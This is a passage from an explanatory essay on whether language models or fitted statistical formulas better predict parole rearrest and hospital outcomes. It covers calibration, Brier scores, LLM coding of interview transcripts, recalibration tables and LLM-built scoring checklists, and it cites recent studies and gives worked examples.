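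With no examples in the prompt, GPT-5.3 had an AUC of 87 percent, compared with 91 for XGBoost. It ranked patients by risk nearly as well as XGBoost did, but its probabilities were far too high. Kuo and colleagues did not formally analyze calibration, but their figures allow a rough check. GPT-5.3 gave about 237 patients a risk of at least 50 percent, and 83 of them (35 percent) died. XGBoost gave 67 patients a risk that high, and 50 of them (75 percent) died. To balance missed deaths against false alarms, the researchers had to set the cutoff at 86 percent for GPT-5.3 and 16 percent for XGBoost.

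When the prompt included examples, GPT-5.3 gave about 300 patients a risk of at least 50 percent, and only 28 percent of them died. The examples were all patients who died, which may have made death look like the normal outcome. Asking the model to reason first reduced the number of false alarms. All four versions of the prompt had AUCs within about a point of each other, so a study that reported only AUC would have missed most of the prompts' effects. *A real-world feasibility evaluation of LLM-based clinical prediction* observes that most evaluations measure a single quality, typically the one AUC measures.

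Another weakness of the procedure was that each version of the prompt contained all 435 patients, so one patient's estimated risk could depend on who else was on the list. A formula would give that patient the same estimate regardless of the others.

Language models overstated risk in other studies too. The GPT model in the heart disease study predicted that 23 of the 30 patients were ill, when 15 were. The 100 language model predictions that clinical experts reviewed for *ClinicRealm* included 60 false alarms and one missed case. Neither sample is large, and Zhu and colleagues may not have chosen the *ClinicRealm* predictions to be representative. As in the newspaper example, the models may overstate risk because people write more about patients who die than about those who recover without incident. Models may also have learned from human raters that it is safer to warn.

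If the model ranks people correctly by risk but its estimates are too high or too low overall, a board can correct them by comparing them with local outcomes, but those outcomes then become part of the procedure.

### Why averages favor a fitted rule

Recht offers a mathematical reason to expect fitted methods to win, and it also shows when they might not. He starts by sorting people into groups with identical data. Everyone in a group must get the same prediction, p, because the method can't tell them apart. If a share q of the group turns out to have the outcome, the group's average Brier score is

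q × (1 − p)² + (1 − q) × p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the prediction. The second is zero when p equals q, so the best prediction is the group's rate. In a group where 30 percent are arrested, predicting 30 percent gives a score of .21, predicting 20 percent gives .22 and predicting 50 percent gives .25. Recht shows that for any way of scoring predictions one by one and averaging the results, the best prediction depends only on that rate. If two men have identical data and a psychologist adjusts the prediction for one because he seems a surer case, the adjustment can only move it away from the best prediction.

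Nobody knows q in advance. A fitted rule estimates it from past cases, which works if the future resembles the past. Recht warns that it often doesn't, since populations change faster than people update their formulas, and some medical risk scores stay the same for decades. Either way, the method that comes closest to the rate scores best, and counting past rates is the obvious way to come close.

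This argument does not depend on how a method arrives at p. A language model that has never seen the board's records will do well if its guess is near q, and it only needs to beat the board's table, which has errors of its own. If the true rate is 30 percent, a rate counted from 10 past men will typically be off by about 14 percentage points. The typical error falls to about 5 points with 100 men and to between 1 and 2 points with 1,000. A language model whose guesses were typically off by 8 points would do better than a table with fewer than about 33 past men in the group, and worse than a table with more.

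Results from *ClinicRealm* fit this pattern. For predicting deaths from the Boston structured records, the best conventional method trained on 10 patients reached an AUC of 80 percent, compared with 86 percent for GPT-4o with its best prompt. The same conventional method reached 94 percent when trained on all the available data. In records of Covid patients from a hospital in Wuhan, however, one conventional method reached 99 percent after training on only 10 patients, so the language model doesn't always have an advantage when data is scarce. In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) cite earlier findings that language models do better than conventional methods when there is little training data. They work for a company, TinyPred, and hope to make it possible to base predictions on a few tens of patients.

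The board can't look up which time and place a frozen language model's estimate of the rate comes from. The estimate may reflect Burgess's Illinois in the 1920s, New York in 2015, or a mixture of the two. The board can see that its own table covers releases from 2012 to 2015 and decide whether those years are still a good guide.

Recht's argument that a fitted rule predicts best almost by definition does not hold when the data are transcripts. No two men have the same hearing, so each group contains one man, and its rate is either 0 or 100 percent. The best prediction in hindsight is whatever the man did, but no past case has exactly his data. Any method therefore needs a criterion for which earlier hearings are similar enough to learn from, and past cases give no useful rate until somebody has chosen how to group the men.

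Transcripts can also raise the limit on how accurate predictions can be. Suppose 100 men have identical administrative records, and 30 of them will be arrested. No method that uses only those records can get a Brier score below .21. But suppose the transcripts show that 50 of the men have a job and a home waiting, and 10 percent of them will be arrested, while the other 50 have neither, and 50 percent of them will be. A perfect method would then score .17. A language model that predicted 20 and 40 percent would be off by 10 percentage points for each group but would still score .18, better than any method that used only the records. GPT-5 could have beaten the ensemble in this way without contradicting Recht or Meehl, who compared methods that had the same data.

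To answer Meehl's question about GPT-5, researchers would have to fit a formula to the content of the transcripts and compare its predictions with GPT-5's. They would need more hearings, because by Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per variable, 113 men are enough for a regression with only five to seven variables.

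## A language model that codes the interview while a formula makes the prediction

Before researchers can fit a formula to parole hearings, someone has to turn each transcript into numbers. People can do this, but slowly. A language model could instead read each transcript and answer a fixed list of questions, such as whether the prisoner has a job waiting. A regression fitted to past parolees would then combine the answers into a prediction.

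Grove and Meehl accepted this arrangement when a human did the coding. They allowed an actuarial formula to use a skilled clinician's rating, or a nurse's note that a patient was "withdrawn", because the formula still combined the data. They even suggested tape-recording case conferences to collect the facts and simple inferences that clinicians raised, as material for a local formula.

A 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn shows why it can help to divide the work this way. Doctors rated biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer that was then usually fatal, on nine features they considered relevant and on the overall severity of the disease. All the patients eventually died. According to Dawes, the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, and some of the correlations went in the wrong direction. A formula that combined the nine feature ratings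 did predict survival time, though Dawes and colleagues call its success modest. The doctors had recorded useful information that their overall ratings did not reflect.

Dawes concludes that experts are much better at selecting and coding information than at integrating it. In another example, from the Pennsylvania parole study, interviewers' ratings of assaultive potential correlated .27 with the seriousness of the new crimes parolees were convicted of, while a yes-or-no record of past heroin use correlated .45.

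### Ten questions and a regression

Suppose a board has a language model answer two questions about each hearing: does the man have a job offer, and does he have a place to live? A clerk takes the number of earlier convictions from his record. A logistic regression fitted to past parolees might then use these invented weights, counting each "yes" as 1 and each "no" as 0:

sum = −1.0 + 0.4 × earlier convictions − 0.8 × job offer − 0.6 × place to live

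risk = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−sum))

Mr. Adams has two convictions. He tells the board that a welding shop will hire him and that he will live with his sister. His sum is −1.0 + 0.8 − 0.8 − 0.6 = −1.6, so his risk is 17 percent.

When a formula combines the model's answers, that step again has an explicit rule and weights derived from outcomes. Mr. Adams can see how much the job offer helps him, and the board can say which past parolees that weight came from. The procedure is only partly repeatable. The regression always gives the same risk for the same answers, but the model may answer a question differently on another run or when the hearing is worded differently. Each changed answer moves the sum by a known amount.

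Choosing the questions and reading each transcript still require judgment. Grove and Meehl accepted interpretive items in Wittman's scale but left open how much interpretation an item should contain. They did not know whether the scale would have done better if psychiatrists had rated the three parts of the "anal" character separately. A parole board could likewise ask whether a man shows remorse, or ask the less interpretive question of whether he has apologized to the victim.

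Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026) compared this arrangement with direct prediction in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, using Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, for both. Haiku wrote ten yes-or-no features and checked each case for them, and a logistic regression fitted to the known answers combined the results. Over 15 rounds, they then told Haiku which cases the regression had misclassified and which features had not helped, and had it write replacements. For comparison, they fitted a regression to word counts. The table gives the percentage of test cases each method classified correctly.

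| Task | Haiku's direct answer | Regression on ten coded features | Regression on word counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news story | 89.7 | 81.3 | 80.0 |
| Emotion in an online comment | 38.7 | 41.0 | 31.3 |
| Borrower at risk of default | 50.7 | 69.0 | 62.3 |

When Haiku predicted default directly, it was barely better than guessing because it labeled 77 to 85 percent of the borrowers as at risk and recognized at most about a quarter of the safe ones. The regression largely corrected this bias because it was fitted to borrowers whose outcomes were known. Each test used only about 100 cases, so chance could easily explain the 2-point gap for emotions, but it is unlikely to explain the 18-point gap.

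Direct answers were better for news stories, whose topic is usually plain from the text. Ten yes-or-no answers also leave out most of a story. They have only 1,024 possible combinations, so the regression can distinguish at most that many kinds of article.

Parole resembles the credit task because both involve predicting a future outcome. But the borrowers' files were credit reports, with numbers written out as text. One feature was whether a borrower had at least one account insolvent for more than 60 days, which a simple program could check without a language model. The comparison also didn't include a regression fitted to the original numbers, which a bank would normally try first. The result is good evidence for fitting a formula to outcomes, but weaker evidence that a language model can code an interview well.

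Nath, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures*, studied 982 women and 1,649 men in minimum-security treatment units of correctional facilities, where residents wrote short notes praising or correcting one another. The researchers had about 206,000 of these notes and knew who had returned to prison within three years. Predictions from background facts alone had an AUC only slightly above 50 percent. Adding the notes raised it to between 70 and 72 percent.

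Nath and colleagues ran the notes through BERT, an early language model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, and fitted a penalized regression to those numbers. They also tried fine-tuning BERT itself. The regression's weights are derived from outcomes, and its predictions are repeatable, but none of the 768 numbers stands for anything a resident could recognize, such as breaking a rule. To study a separate question, how residents influence one another, the researchers had another model score the notes on four readable categories, including rule violations and personal growth, and compared its scores with people's judgments. A parole board would need variables like those categories to explain a prediction to Mr. Adams.

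### When the coding is wrong

Suppose the model misses Mr. Adams's remark about the welding shop and records that he has no job offer. His sum rises to −0.8 and his risk to 31 percent. The regression has worked correctly, and the 31 percent figure doesn't reveal the mistake. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that any coding error passes directly into the data used to fit the formula.

Coding errors also affect the formula's weights. If a fifth of the variation in a coded variable is random noise, an ordinary regression on that variable alone will estimate its effect at about four-fifths of the true size. *Measuring What Cannot Be Surveyed* (2026), a study in labor economics, used a language model's ratings of occupations in a regression. Correcting for error with a second model's ratings increased the estimated effect by 25 percent. The correction assumes that the two models' errors are unrelated,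 which may not be true if both learned from similar text.

The smaller weight is appropriate for prediction, because noisy information should have less influence. But it suits only the coder that produced the noise. If the board switches to a model that codes job offers more accurately, the old weight will be too small, and the board should refit the regression.

The main reply to the objection is that people can audit the coding. They can code a random sample of transcripts without seeing the model's answers, then compare their answers with the model's. If the model makes a mistake in 3 percent of files, a sample of 100 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one file with a mistake. The board can also audit the coding in the same month as the hearings, but it must wait years to learn whether the predictions were right.

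Such audits have found large differences. *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research* (2025) compared human coding of interviews with 20 people to coding by two versions of a language model. Both versions missed the same 44 percent of the passages that the human coders had selected. One version returned 251 supposed excerpts, of which 68 were interpretive summaries rather than quotations. A board could easily catch such errors by requiring a quotation for every answer and having a program search the transcript for it. The search would show that Mr. Adams mentioned the welding shop, but a person would still have to decide whether his remark amounted to a job offer.

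In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), human coders spent an average of 12 hours each on 21 interviews with survivors of firearm violence and settled on 11 themes. The best runs of two small Llama models covered all 11, while the worst runs missed some, including fights that had led to hospital visits. Covering all 11 is less impressive than it sounds, because the models proposed about 3,000 different codes on average, and a list that long is likely to cover most themes.

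Both studies gave the models more freedom than a parole board would. Finding every important passage in an interview is harder than answering whether a man has a job offer. But an audit of the model's coding is only as reliable as the human coding it is compared with. If two people often disagree about whether a man shows remorse, their answers can't be used to check whether the model coded remorse correctly.

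An audit of 100 files also can't rule out an undetected mistake in Mr. Adams's own file. The board could give him the coding sheet before the hearing ends so that he can check it. Unlike Loomis, he could then work out how a correction should change his predicted risk. Recording his job offer lowers it from 31 to 17 percent.

### Facts with no place on the sheet

Even a perfect coder records only the items on the coding sheet. If Mr. Adams mentions that the friend with whom he committed both burglaries has died, the regression above cannot use that fact, but a language model that predicts directly from the transcript can.

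How much this matters is an empirical question. Dawes and colleagues report that the psychology department at Oregon decided to automatically reject graduate applicants whose grades and test scores fell below a cutoff. In a trial of the rule, Dawes secretly passed along any rejected applicant who seemed to have a strength not reflected in those numbers. His department colleagues didn't notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For each one, there was an applicant above the cutoff with a comparable strength. The trial shows that the missing details would not have changed the committee's choices, but it can't show whether the rejected applicants would have done well.

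Some details that a formula leaves out do improve predictions. In a 1989 study, an intensive-care doctor predicted patients' outcomes better than the APACHE-II scoring system did. Dawes and colleagues suggest that the doctor's examination of the patients may have revealed useful signs that the score omitted. They propose adding such signs to the formula, and note that a later version, APACHE-III, predicted survival better than doctors did.

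A parole board could measure what its own sheet leaves out by borrowing a design from *ClinStructor* (2025). *ClinStructor* fine-tuned language models to predict deaths in intensive care, using either the original admission notes or 50 questions and answers extracted from them. The board could likewise train one model on full interview transcripts and another on the completed sheets. If the transcript model predicted rearrest better, the board would know that its questions had missed something, and it could look for the missing facts in the cases where the two models disagreed most.

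Each added question increases the number of past hearings needed to fit the formula. Dawes's rule of 15 or 20 cases per variable requires 150 to 200 hearings for a sheet with ten questions and 750 to 1,000 for one with 50. A broken leg or a dead accomplice may be decisive for one man but too rare for the formula to weight reliably.

### Recalibrating the model's own estimate

A coding sheet could consist of a single question: how likely is this man to be rearrested? The model would then again be combining the information. The formula would only convert the model's percentage into one that matched local rearrest rates, which statisticians call recalibration.

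The work is simple. Grove and Meehl wrote that a clinic could check a borrowed formula by tallying its hits and misses until a few hundred cases had accumulated, a job they would give to a trainee or a supervised clerk. Suppose a board takes the files of 500 men it released at least three years ago, runs each one through a frozen model with a fixed instruction, and looks up who was rearrested. These are invented results:

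| Model's stated risk | Men | Rearrested within three years | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–19% | 50 | 3 | 6% |
| 20–39% | 100 | 12 | 12% |
| 40–59% | 150 | 30 | 20% |
| 60–79% | 120 | 42 | 35% |
| 80–100% | 80 | 44 | 55% |

The model ranks the groups correctly but overstates their risk. From now on, the clerk reports 35 percent when the model gives a man a risk of 70 percent. By Recht's formula for the Brier score, this change lowers the average error for that row from 0.35 (0.35 × 0.65 + 0.35²) to about 0.23.

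The board now has a tested link between the model's score and rearrest. If the scores had been unrelated to rearrest, the observed rate would have been about 26 percent in every row. The table is an explicit rule, and it meets the 1989 standard for an actuarial method if the model's score counts as the data. But the model still judges what matters in a file, and nobody can say how it reached the score. Mr. Adams can learn that 20 percent of men with scores like his were rearrested, but not whether his burglaries or his rule violation put him in that group.

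Recalibration also leaves the score as sensitive to wording as before. The two officers' descriptions of Mr. Adams, which gave risks of 38 and 52 percent, would now give 12 and 20 percent. Each figure is the correct average for the men in its row, but some of those men, like Mr. Adams, are there because of how an officer worded the description.

Some of the rates are uncertain because they come from small groups. With 3 arrests among 50 men, the true rate in the first row could plausibly be from 2 to 16 percent. The table also covers only men the board chose to release, so its rates may be too low for prisoners in general.

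The table is valid for only one model and one instruction. If the provider retires the model, the board must run the 500 files through the replacement and count again. It can do this in a day if it has kept the files and the outcomes. But the new model's training text may include news of the arrests, so its scores could be more accurate on old cases than on new ones.

A board that has more facts on record can put the model's score into a regression alongside age and earlier convictions. If the score repeats what those facts already show, the regression will give it little weight. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, the score added nothing, though none of the recorded facts predicted reoffending well either.

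### Rules that a model writes once

A language model can also help write a rule that is then applied without it. In *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents*, Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar (2026) used GPT-5 to build short medical checklists in which every item counts for one point.

GPT-5 received a description of the data and summary statistics but no individual patient records. It proposed rules, such as a blood test result above a certain level. A program tested each rule on past patients and rejected rules that barely separated patients who had the outcome from those who didn't, or that mostly flagged the same patients as a rule already kept. A language model then checked the remaining rules and removed those that made no medical sense. GPT-5 then proposed combinations of the surviving rules, and the program kept the combination that predicted best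 and set the cutoff.

One checklist predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis. It uses a breathing test that measures how much air a person can force out in one second, as a percentage of the amount expected for someone similar. A patient gets one point for a result of 50 percent or less, another for 30 percent or less, a third for a drop of at least 15 percent from the best result in five years, and a fourth for long treatment with intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. A nurse can add up the points without a computer. For example, a patient whose result is 28 percent gets two points from that result alone and is at high risk.

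On eight hospital prediction tasks, the checklists had an average AUC of 71 percent, compared with 72 for logistic regression and 73 for a decision tree. The average fell to 59 when the language model wrote a checklist without testing its rules on patient data, so most of the improvement over guessing depended on the outcome data. The cystic fibrosis checklist, built with data from British patients, also did better than established guidelines on Canadian patients.

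A finished checklist has all three properties. It is explicit and repeatable, and data from past patients determined which rules got a weight of one and which got zero. All the judgment happens during development, as Grove, Zald and colleagues required. The checklists will still work after GPT-5 is shut down, because nobody needs GPT-5 to use them.

The language model does limit what the checklist can contain, because nobody tests a rule it never proposes. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues acknowledge that this approach can miss useful patterns. For example, a language model might never propose a rule about the bursts of file activity that the Vanderbilt trees could use. The researchers also say that a short checklist cannot capture everything about a patient and that clinical judgment remains essential.

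These checklists use measurements that hospitals already record, so they would not help a board working from a transcript. *Long Text to Predictive Features* (2026) describes a method for long documents in which a language model writes programs that extract features from the text. Researchers improve the programs by testing them on past cases. In use, only the frozen programs extract features, and XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, combines them. On all four data sets, this method had the highest AUC of those compared.

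Frozen code reads a transcript the same way every time, but less flexibly than a language model. A program that looks for "job" or "employment" would miss Mr. Adams's remark that a welding shop will take him on, unless its developers had anticipated the phrase. And if hundreds of small trees combine the features, Mr. Adams can see what the program extracted from his hearing but cannot work out his risk by hand. Replacing the trees with a regression would let him do so, but might make the predictions less accurate.
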